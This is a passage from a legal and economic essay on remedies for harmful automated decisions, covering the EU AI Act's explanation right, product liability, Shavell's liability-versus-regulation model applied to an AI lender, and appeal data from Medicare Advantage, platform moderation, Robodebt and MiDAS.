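Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a right with a more subjective trigger. It covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants. If a person considers that such a decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

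A person often cannot show that a decision harmed her rights until she knows how the deployer made it, so it helps if the trigger requires only that she believes it did. But a refused borrower may still struggle to meet this requirement. She has no fundamental right to a loan, so she would have to point to another violation, such as discrimination or misuse of her data.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds less for the many borrowers who get an explanation under the consumer credit directive. It adds more for a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who studied an AI ranking, because genuine human involvement takes that decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but not to correction or review.

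Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but it depends on the postponed rules that classify a system as high-risk. If someone requests an explanation before that date, the deployer could argue that the right does not yet apply to any system.

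### The case for a right to contest

An explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot act on it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should be able to challenge significant AI decisions. They modelled this right on due process, the US constitutional principle that government must treat people fairly when it takes away something important, usually by giving them notice and a chance to be heard. The constitutional guarantee binds governments but not private lenders, so a legislature would have to create a similar right against businesses.

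Due process helps make decisions accurate, because the person affected often knows facts that the decision-maker lacks. It also respects her dignity by letting her answer a decision about her own life. American courts decide how much process a government owes someone by weighing that person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

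The lender example shows how that weighing might work for a private business. Suppose 600 of its 30,000 refusals are wrong and each wrong refusal costs the borrower €500. Each review costs €10, and reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals they check. Reviewing every refusal would cost €300,000 and save borrowers €150,000. If only 3,000 people ask for a review, including 400 who were wrongly refused, the reviews cost €30,000 and save borrowers €100,000. A right to contest can therefore be worth having even when reviewing every refusal is not, provided people with good cases are more likely to ask. They may not be more likely to ask if the letter gives no sign of a mistake.

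Kaminski and Urban distinguish between rules, which fix in advance what a company must do, and standards, which leave more to judgement in each case. They also separate laws that only set a procedure from those that give the person contesting a decision a substantive ground for winning. American copyright law is close to a procedural rule, because it sets detailed steps for disputing the removal of online material. The GDPR's right to contest is a procedural standard, because it requires companies to allow a challenge but hardly specifies how. American law on credit card bills gives the customer a substantive rule, because it defines what counts as a billing error and what the card issuer must do about it.

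Fixed rules are easier to apply to thousands of disputes and easier for a regulator to check. Flexible standards suit unusual cases better, but they can let a company design the process for challenging its own decisions. Colorado's SB 26-189 uses both, with a fixed 30-day deadline for the letter and a "commercially reasonable" limit on the review. The act provides no substantive ground for overturning a refusal, so unless another law forbids the decision, a reviewer who considers all the evidence can still uphold a refusal based on a harsh lending policy.

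Kaminski and Urban wanted this right in addition to advance regulation, which most American proposals focused on at the time. Testing a system before use can lower its error rate, but if 1% of the lender's decisions are still wrong, 1,000 people need a way to correct them. Individual challenges are also a poor way to find patterns such as the gap between ethnic groups. In 2026 Colorado kept a right of the kind they proposed but repealed much of its advance regulation.

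### Liability for damage

Unlike these rights to explanation or review, liability can compensate the borrower for a mistake, once she has suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

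The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, though rules on evidence give them some help. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later, through an update or continued learning under its control.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Death and personal injury count, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. Damage to property counts too, except damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally. If faulty software in an insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin, or a faulty heating controller starts a fire in someone's home, the victim can claim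 against the manufacturer.

A refused borrower usually cannot claim compensation under the directive. If the mix-up with her namesake costs her a €2,000 deposit on a flat, she has lost money without any injury to her body, property or data, which lawyers call pure economic loss. The directive's preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, and an unfair refusal typically causes one or more of these.

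Even if the refusal made her ill, she would have to show a defect, which the directive defines as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. That test suits a pump or a heating controller much better than a credit model, whose mistakes do not normally endanger anyone. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it usually does not cover a lender that merely uses bought-in software. A lender that built the software for its own use could count as a manufacturer.

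One reason to exclude pure economic loss from strict liability is that a developer could not easily predict or insure it. A single scoring error can affect thousands of borrowers, each of whom might have used the loan differently, whereas a burnt house has one owner and a value that an expert can estimate. Because of the exclusion, a borrower must instead claim compensation under the GDPR, if a breach of it caused her loss, or rely on national contract, negligence or discrimination law.

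The European Commission tried to make some of those other claims easier. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people prove fault-based claims under national law, through access to evidence and a presumption about causation. It covered more than physical damage, and the Commission gave the example of a job applicant discriminated against by recruitment software. The proposal would not have made a refusal unlawful where national law allowed it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The rejected applicant can still sue under national discrimination law, but without the proposed help with evidence.

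## The economic model of liability and regulation

The EU's withdrawn directive would have helped people win compensation for harm they had suffered. Economists are usually more interested in how the prospect of paying compensation changes behaviour before any harm occurs. Shavell identified four considerations that favour either liability or regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He built a mathematical model around three of them in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Both papers appeared in journals in 1984.

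### Shavell's four considerations

People who create a risk often know more about it than any official does, which favours liability. In one of Shavell's examples, a man cuts down a tree in his garden and it hits his neighbour's garage. He could judge that risk much better than a regulator could. If he has to pay for the damage, he has a reason to use that knowledge, and nobody needs to write a rule about his tree. Regulation does better when everyone knows the danger, as with speeding past a school, or when only specialists can assess it, as with many chemicals.

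Regulation also has an advantage over liability when those who cause harm could not pay for it. Suppose a hotel fire could do €10 million of damage and the owner has €1 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives the owner no more reason to prevent a €10 million fire than a €1 million one. Economists call people or firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause *judgment-proof*. A rule that requires sprinklers applies regardless of the owner's wealth.

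Liability is also a weaker deterrent if victims do not sue. A person with lung cancer may not know whether her workplace, medical X-rays or neither caused it. Harm may also appear decades later, or affect so many people so slightly that none of them finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, noted that victims often know better than the state who harmed them and how badly, which makes them good enforcers. But they are poor enforcers if they breathe in a carcinogen they cannot see or smell. A borrower with a wrong credit score is in between, because she knows she was refused but not that a mistake was the reason.

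Liability is generally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts and lawyers have work to do only after harm has happened. In Shavell's numerical example, the average chance of an accident under liability is about 0.03%. If each accident cost $200 to settle, the system would cost about six cents per party, less than any inspection would. Inspecting only a random sample of parties would narrow the gap. Some rules are also very cheap to enforce, such as a minimum chimney height that an official can check from the street, while lawsuits over pollution that affects millions of people are not.

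In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), Donald Wittman described the choice between regulation and liability as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For a lender, the inputs would include its software, its data and the time its staff spend on each file, and the outputs would be its decisions and their effects on borrowers. Monitoring outputs is cheaper if bad ones are rare and easy to recognise.

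Shavell thought these considerations roughly explain what societies do. They mostly leave harm from falling trees to the courts, and regulate explosives, drugs and pollution. He added that the match is only approximate, because interest groups also influence which activities a government regulates.

### The formal model

In the model, a party spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

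x + p(x)h

Society does best if a party spends on care until one more dollar would reduce expected harm by only one dollar. A party that could do more harm should therefore take more care.

A party that faces liability does a different sum. It pays only if the victim makes a successful claim, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses x to minimise

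x + q p(x) min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If every victim succeeds and the party can always pay, its costs are the same as society's, and it takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is. If an accident would do $100,000 of harm, half of all victims succeed and the party has $60,000, it takes only as much care as would suit a $30,000 accident.

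A regulator can require a level of care, s, from everyone who engages in the activity, whatever their assets and however rarely victims sue. Shavell assumed that the regulator knows how harm varies across all the parties but cannot tell how much any particular party would do. It therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and the best it can do is to minimise

s + p(s)E(h)

where E(h) is the average harm. The solution is the level of care that suits a party of average dangerousness, so safer parties spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

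Liability thus leads every party to take too little care, but dangerous parties still take more care than safe ones, at least until the harm exceeds their assets. Regulation sets a standard that is right for the average party and ignores the differences between parties. Regulation is better if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are much alike, because a uniform standard then fits nearly everyone. Liability is better if the parties vary widely and most victims succeed against defendants who can pay.

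Shavell's main result is that combining liability and regulation usually works better than using either alone. Each party then takes the greater of the care the regulatory standard requires and the care liability would lead it to take. The standard stops the safer parties from taking too little care, and liability gives the more dangerous ones a reason to take more than the minimum.

The best standard is lower when liability is also in force. Without liability, relaxing the standard saves money for safe parties but makes every dangerous party less careful. With liability, many dangerous parties already take more care than the standard requires, so relaxing it does not affect them. The regulator can then set the standard to suit only the parties that would otherwise fall below it, which are less dangerous than average.

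In Shavell's numerical example, the harm that parties could do is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of care, the right amount for the average harm of $55,000. If the parties have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. It then affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability leads all the others to spend more. The best standard is $76 with assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, and $86.12 again with assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance. In that last case, liability leads no party to take more care than the standard requires.

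Using liability and regulation together is therefore not always better than using one alone. Regulation alone does just as well as both together if q or y is very low. Liability alone is best if every victim sues and every party can pay, because any standard that changed behaviour would only make safe parties spend too much on precautions.

Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that the parties do not. Suppose the parties all expect a shared component of the harm to be $10,000, and only the regulator knows its true size. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 of care if the parties' estimate is right and $81 if the component is actually $20,000. If it is actually zero, fear of liability already makes the parties too careful, and the regulator should not set a standard.

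### The lender example

Suppose that half of the lender's 100,000 automated decisions are risky, perhaps because the applicants have short or unusual credit histories, and that the software gets 2% of these wrong. It gets 0.1% of the other, safe half wrong. An error, whether a wrong refusal or a loan the applicant cannot repay, costs the applicant €3,000 on average. A full check takes 40 minutes, which costs €20 at €30 an hour. Assume for now that a full check catches every error, although real checkers miss some.

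| Decisions checked | Cost of checks | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1,050 | €3.15 million | €3.15 million |
| All | €2.0 million | 0 | €0 | €2.0 million |
| Risky half only | €1.0 million | 50 | €0.15 million | €1.15 million |

The lender should check only the risky half. An unchecked risky decision has an expected harm of €60 (2% of €3,000), which is three times the cost of a check. An unchecked safe decision has an expected harm of €3. In Shavell's model, the parties differ in how much harm they could do, while these decisions differ in how likely they are to be wrong. The same reasoning applies because only expected harm matters here.

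A regulator that cannot tell risky applications from safe ones has to require checks on all of them or none of them. If a share r of the decisions is risky, the average expected harm per decision is 60r + 3(1 − r) euros. This exceeds the €20 cost of a check if r is more than 17/57, or about 30%. If half the decisions are risky, the regulator should require checks on every decision. That saves €1.15 million compared with no oversight, but it costs €850,000 more than checking only the risky half.

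A lender that faces liability can use its own knowledge of which applications are risky to choose which decisions to check. Suppose it must pay €3,000 for each successful claim, and a share q of victims succeed. An unchecked risky decision then costs it 60q euros on average, so checking is worthwhile only if q is more than one third. It never checks a safe decision, because that would save it only €3 even if every victim succeeded, which is less than the check costs. Liability therefore produces the best outcome if q is above one third and has no effect if it is below. Real lenders would respond more gradually, since their applications vary in risk by degrees, but a small change in how often victims succeed could still have a large effect.

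A court could make up for a low q by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) showed that if injurers pay with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. If only one wrong decision in ten led to a successful claim, the lender would have to pay €30,000 per successful claim, and an unchecked risky decision would again cost it €60 on average. However, someone has to estimate q, and the lender is less likely to be able to pay larger damages.

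These figures leave out the cost of handling claims. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. If the lender checks the risky half and the victims of the remaining 50 errors all receive €3,000, administration adds at least €150,000. The compensation itself adds nothing to the total, because it only moves a loss from the applicant to the lender. If administration costs one dollar per dollar of compensation, liability would cost €1.3 million in all, well below the €2.0 million for checking everything, which doesn't include the cost of inspections.

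Combining regulation and liability has no advantage in this example, because a lender that already checks every decision fully can do nothing more in response to liability. The combination helps only if the regulatory standard is less demanding. A regulator could, for instance, require lenders to confirm each applicant's identity against a second source, which would catch the mix-up with a namesake at little cost. Liability could then give lenders a reason to check the risky files more closely.

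### When the legal standard is uncertain

Shavell's model uses strict liability. Under the negligence rule, a party pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, and it may not know in advance how much care the court will require. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that this uncertainty makes negligence liability inefficient on its own, even if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

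Uncertainty about how courts will rule can lead firms to take more care or less. A firm that takes the right amount of care might still lose in court, and can reduce that risk by doing more. But a firm that does too little might still win, which gives it less reason to take care. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) found that slight uncertainty leads to too much care, and great uncertainty to too little. They gave car accidents as an example of a familiar risk, where courts have long settled what drivers must do, and genetic engineering as an example of a new one.

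A minimum safety standard makes firms more careful, because in the model no court will then accept less care than the standard requires. The standard therefore helps if firms would otherwise take too little care and does harm if they already take too much. Kolstad and colleagues also found that the best minimum is below the socially best level of care, because firms will exceed the minimum to reduce the risk of losing in court. This agrees with Shavell's result, although their argument is different.

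Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found a gap in the proofs. A firm that expects to lose some cases should consider the average damages in the cases it loses, which may differ from the average over all accidents. They closed the gap by assuming that courts base damages on the harm a firm could have expected rather than the harm that happened, and that the court's view does not affect the chance of an accident. They called these assumptions mild.

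AI lending is probably closer to genetic engineering than to driving. Colorado's duty of reasonable care, since repealed, was vague. If companies would have responded by testing too little, even a modest minimum requirement would have helped. If fear of lawsuits would have made them test too much, the requirement would have added to the waste. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argued in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that because courts make errors, complying with a standard set in advance should sometimes reduce or eliminate a firm's liability.

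### Applying the model to the two triggers

Like liability, a harm trigger depends on victims, so q is low for both if borrowers do not suspect mistakes. A process trigger avoids that weakness but, like regulation, is blunt because it treats the lender's safe decisions the same as its risky ones.

The advantage in administrative cost applies less well to AI decisions. Shavell (2012) argued that the negligence rule is cheaper to enforce than regulation because harm triggers it, and that courts can therefore examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do. This advantage depends on accidents being rare, but adverse outcomes such as loan refusals are common. The lender refuses 30,000 people a year and makes 1,050 errors, so a right triggered by every refusal would apply nearly 30 times for each error. A lender that received thousands of requests could not give each one the attention that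 a court gives to an accident.

A right to contest is also a much weaker incentive than liability, because a lender that loses an appeal has to redo the decision but does not pay for the harm. If redoing a decision costs €20, an unchecked risky decision costs the lender 40 cents on average, even if every error leads to a successful appeal. Checking the decision beforehand would cost €20, so waiting for complaints is cheaper. The lender also spends money on appeals from people the software correctly refused, but more accurate software would not necessarily discourage those appeals. The lender has other reasons to avoid some errors, such as the interest it loses when it refuses a reliable borrower, but those reasons exist without a right to contest.

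Courts can't fix this weakness by multiplying damages, because there are no damages to multiply. But an appeal can get the borrower her loan, which damages can't do. In the model, liability makes an error less likely, while a right to contest reduces the harm after an error has happened, provided the new decision comes while she still needs the money.

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that negligence liability alone is inefficient if victims can affect their own exposure to risk and are only partially compensated. Adding regulation may then be best. They had death and serious injury in mind, but a borrower whose only remedy for a bad decision is a new one also bears much of her own loss. Their result therefore gives some reason to combine a right to contest decisions with requirements that apply in advance.

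A right to refuse automation differs from safety regulation because the person it protects can give it up. A restaurant's customers cannot waive its hygiene inspection, but a borrower can consent to an automated decision or fail to opt out. Suppose one applicant in a hundred opts out, without knowing whether her application is risky. Employees then decide 1,000 applications at a cost of €20,000 and prevent about 10 of the 1,050 errors. This is worth doing because those errors would have cost applicants about €31,500, but 99% of the errors remain.

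Waivers would matter less if borrowers understood the risk. Shavell notes that customers who know exactly how dangerous a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even without liability. A borrower with a steady salary and a long credit history might sensibly choose software for a quicker answer, while someone who shares a name with a defaulter might prefer to wait for an employee. In practice, neither is likely to know the lender's error rates, and the second borrower may not know that the defaulter exists.

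Some process triggers are closer to regulation than others. The platform work directive requires a human to decide on a suspension, and a driver cannot waive that requirement. Even so, it is looser than the standard in Shavell's model, which fixes how much care a party takes. If a rule requires only that a human take part, the lender can try to satisfy it with 30-second approvals at 25 cents each.

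### Fairness, dignity and compensation

Shavell's measure of success is the total cost of precautions and harm. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), he accepted that people care about corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer should compensate the victim, but usually excluded it to keep the analysis simple. He also set aside how legal rules distribute gains and losses, because he argued that a government can correct any unfairness between rich and poor through taxes and benefits. But taxes and benefits based on income cannot correct the unfairness if a lender's software wrongly refuses more people from one ethnic group than from another, because they do not distinguish between applicants who earn the same.

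The economic model does not treat compensation as a separate goal either. Shavell argues that insurance compensates victims much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so a society that did not need to discourage carelessness would do better to abolish liability and rely on insurance. This is persuasive for car accidents and house fires, which insurers routinely cover. But a borrower would probably struggle to find insurance against a wrongful loan refusal, and without liability she might get nothing.

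The model also leaves out the objection that a person should not have to accept a machine's judgment about her life, however accurate it is. If the software correctly refuses a borrower and nobody tells her why, there is no error and therefore no harm under the model. Under Kaminski and Urban's argument from dignity, the lender still owed her a chance to answer. A legislature that agreed, and thought a person should look at every application, could still require checks on all 100,000 decisions. In the lender example, this would cost €850,000 a year more than checking only the risky half, or €8.50 more per applicant.

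## How much harm is noticed and contested

In Shavell's model, q is a single number, the chance that a harmful decision leads to a successful claim or appeal. In practice, a borrower has to get through several steps before anyone corrects a mistake, and she can drop out at any of them.

### The detection chain

Suppose the lender's software refuses a borrower because someone with the same name defaulted. She has to learn that the lender has made a decision about her, then that it was wrong, and connect the mistake to the software or its data. She has to complain to the right office in time. Finally, her complaint has to succeed, which in court can require proving that the error caused her loss.

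If 70% of the people who reach each of the five steps get past it, q is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% per step it is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%. In the lender example, liability changes the lender's behaviour only if q is above one third, which requires about 80% of people to get past each step.

The weakest step affects q the most. If 90% of people get past each of four steps but only 10% get past the fifth, q is below 7%. Raising that 10% to 20% would double q, while raising one of the other steps from 90% to 100% would increase q by only a ninth.

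Not every challenge requires all five steps. A borrower can ask the lender to reconsider a decision without knowing that it was wrong or that software was involved. Someone who sues for compensation usually needs to know both. So q is probably lower for liability than for a right to contest.

### Denied care and removed posts

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. The plans often require approval before a patient receives expensive care, and some insurers use AI to review these requests. The published figures show how people respond to denials, but they do not separate AI decisions from staff decisions or measure how often AI is wrong.

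The newest figures come from HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, which studied decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024 about care after a hospital stay. The figures for nursing facilities are from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026). The figures for the two kinds of hospital are from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The figures for all services cover the whole of 2024 and are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

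| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

Across all services, insurers denied 4.1 million requests, at least in part. They reversed about 380,000 of those denials on appeal and left some 3.7 million in place, even though patients are in a fairly good position to appeal. A patient knows that the insurer has refused, and unlike a borrower, she has a doctor who already thinks she needs the treatment and can help her argue for it.

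Complaining about a removed post is easier still. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a free internal complaint procedure to users whose posts or accounts they restrict. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Those that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the decisions challenged, at least in part. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a lower rate for the whole period since the act took effect, with platforms reversing 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged.

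TikTok alone decided 15.4 million complaints in that half-year and reversed its original decision in 46.2% of them. The share of its decisions that users challenged is harder to work out because TikTok reported two different totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok reported 259 million moderation actions in its transparency report but submitted only 169 million to the EU's public database, 91% of them fully automated. Users therefore challenged roughly 6% or 9% of the decisions, and TikTok reversed 3% or 4%, depending on the total used. Snapchat's two totals differ so much that its complaint rate could be below 1% or about 5%.

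Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but hardly any do. Maynard found about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints. Time limits also exclude some people. Appeals Centre Europe accepted disputes about removed content only if the platform had removed it in the last six months (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

### What reversal rates show

People are more likely to appeal a denial if they have a strong case, so the Medicare Advantage figures don't show that four in five of all denials are wrong. A doctor may also send documents that were missing the first time, so the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence it had. KFF suggests that an insurer may prefer to give in early, because a rejected appeal goes to an independent reviewer and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating.

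Reversal rates also depend on who runs the process. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022, but only 28.7% of those appeals succeeded.

A count of reversals can still show the minimum number of errors a system has made. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives an example in which a platform removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 on appeal. If each reversal corrects a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of which users appealed. A platform that had promised an error rate below 3% would have missed its target, unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than a mistake, such as new evidence from the user.

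This minimum is valid before all the appeals have arrived, so a regulator could act as soon as the count passed the limit. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders have nothing to compare the count with.

Successful appeals show only the minimum share of decisions that were wrong, and the true share can be much higher. In Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed 9% of denials in 2024 after an appeal and upheld 2%, and nobody appealed the other 89%. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

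To narrow that range, reviewers have to check decisions that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Billing experts and doctors reviewed the eligible files and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the success rate on appeal.

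Insurers had corrected few of those mistakes. Denials that broke the coverage rules but were reversed by the insurer within three months made up 3% of all denials. Dividing 3 by 13 gives a q of about 23%. This figure is rough because it depends on a handful of sampled cases and leaves out later reversals. Some of the 13% may also have been permissible, because the official guidance did not make clear how far insurers could apply stricter criteria of their own. Still, insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that somebody had appealed, and most of the other mistakes went uncorrected because nobody complained.

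### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two government systems made the same kinds of mistake for years, even though some of their victims complained and won.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), it looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging". This method spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the average with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported earning nothing, so she would appear to owe money. To disprove a debt from 2010, she might need six-year-old payslips.

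*Accountability and justice*, which called for a public inquiry, estimated that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to a larger number of victims, more than 500,000.

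The problem with Robodebt was publicly known long before the scheme ended. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was drawing heavy criticism by the end of 2016. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income only in November 2019, about four years after the scheme began. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, The New Daily (2023) reported.

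In Michigan, the MiDAS system decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and when the state re-examined some of them, 93% of the fraud findings turned out to be wrong. The system wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

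The state then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the whole group, MiDAS made at least 33,000 false accusations, or about six in ten of the cases it flagged. An estimate based only on appeals would have been much higher. Open Minds reports that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, so if the unappealed cases had been just as weak, about 49,000 accusations would have been false.

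Judges noticed the errors within months. By the spring and early summer of 2014, Government Technology reported, people were bringing them documents that disproved the accusations. The agency had already received these documents but had not considered them. In July 2014, Judge Nancy Bondar dismissed one accusation and blamed MiDAS in her decision. The false accusations continued until August 2015, and the wider review came more than a year after that. The state auditor found in 2016 that many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly.

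Robodebt and MiDAS were simple by today's standards. Robodebt's central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to stored records, so a person with the right documents could show where either had gone wrong. But a borrower assessed by a model with hundreds of inputs might have every relevant document and still not find the mistake.

### Harms no individual can see

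Some harms are never contested because the people affected cannot tell that they were harmed. If a lender refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 25% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, 15 of every 40 refusals in the first group would not have happened at the second group's rate. None of the 40 people refused can tell whether they are among the 15.

Comparing results with friends would not help much either. Among 20 people from each group, the expected number of refusals is eight in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000 people from each group, the expected numbers are 400 and 250, which chance could not plausibly explain.

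In its 2026 study, HHS OIG found a gap of this kind by comparing requests across insurers. Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11% of requests from everyone else. The difference may have a medical explanation, and HHS OIG recommended that the government look into it. But a resident with a single denial letter had no way of knowing that the difference existed.

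If software decides who sees an advertisement for a job or a cheap loan, the people who don't see it get no refusal letter and have no refusal to contest. Their chance of passing the first step is zero, so q is zero however good the later steps are. A harm trigger that starts with a refusal therefore does not cover them.

A wrong refusal can also be invisible to the lender. The lender finds out when someone it approved does not repay, but it usually can't tell whether someone it refused would have repaid, because there is no loan to observe. Suppose 600 of its 30,000 refused applicants would have repaid. In its records, those 600 wrong refusals look the same as the 29,400 correct ones. The lender could learn more by approving a small random group of the applicants its software would refuse, but it would lose money on those who defaulted.

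### Who appeals

Some evidence suggests that people with good cases are more likely to appeal. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of all Medicare Advantage denials, but insurers reversed about 23% of the wrongful denials within three months, mostly after appeals.

People also appeal more when more money is involved. An average stay in 2023 cost traditional Medicare $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility. Appeal rates in Medicare Advantage follow the same order, at 36%, 31% and 18%. Cost may not be the only reason, because sicker patients may also have more help from hospital staff.

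Small losses get less attention even when the decisions are bad. According to KFF, only 1.5% of traditional Medicare's denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 were appealed, although 64% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, nearly 20% of denials were appealed and 26% of the appeals succeeded. HHS OIG found in 2019 that an insurer had wrongly denied a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years. Someone who needs a walker may well find it easier to buy one than to appeal.

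Other people cannot appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that disadvantage, disability or distress left some Robodebt recipients unable to answer the letters. An overseer that relied on complaints would hear least about the people most vulnerable to harm from a wrongful debt.

Users who do complain can face suspension. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, almost all of them on YouTube. Platforms need some defence against junk complaints, but the risk of suspension may deter users who are unsure of their case.

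### Why complaints are still useful

A low q weakens the incentive to avoid mistakes, but a faulty system can still be discovered. Suppose one software fault causes all 600 wrong refusals, and each borrower independently has only a 1% chance of a successful complaint. The lender then expects to pay for only six of its 600 mistakes, which is a weak deterrent. But the chance that at least one complaint succeeds is above 99%, and one may be enough to reveal the fault if somebody investigates why that borrower was refused.

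Complainants also find problems that no regulator has thought to look for. In one of HHS OIG's cases, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a cancer patient's radiation therapy, wrongly claiming that nobody had approved it. After the clinic sent a screenshot of the approval, the insurer discovered that its software had misread the approved dates. It paid the bill and corrected the system for everyone. The 171 French drivers who complained about Uber likewise started an investigation that covered far more people. But wider corrections do not follow automatically. In Robodebt and MiDAS, judges corrected individual cases while the agencies carried on as before.

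Legislators can raise q by requiring better notices. In the five-step example, q would rise from 17% to 31% if a clear letter increased both the share of people who learn of the decision and the share who learn that it was wrong from 70% to 95% each. A borrower could recognise the error in a letter that cites a default they never had, but a letter that cites "insufficient income" would do little for someone whose income the software had misread, unless it also gave the income figure the software used.

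Group actions help with claims that are too small to bring alone. The Australian government wrongly recovered about A$2,000 per person from the people it pursued under Robodebt. That was too little for most of them to hire a lawyer, but together they won a A$1.2 billion settlement. Someone still has to discover that the members share a problem, and group actions tend to come late.

### Breaches of process rules

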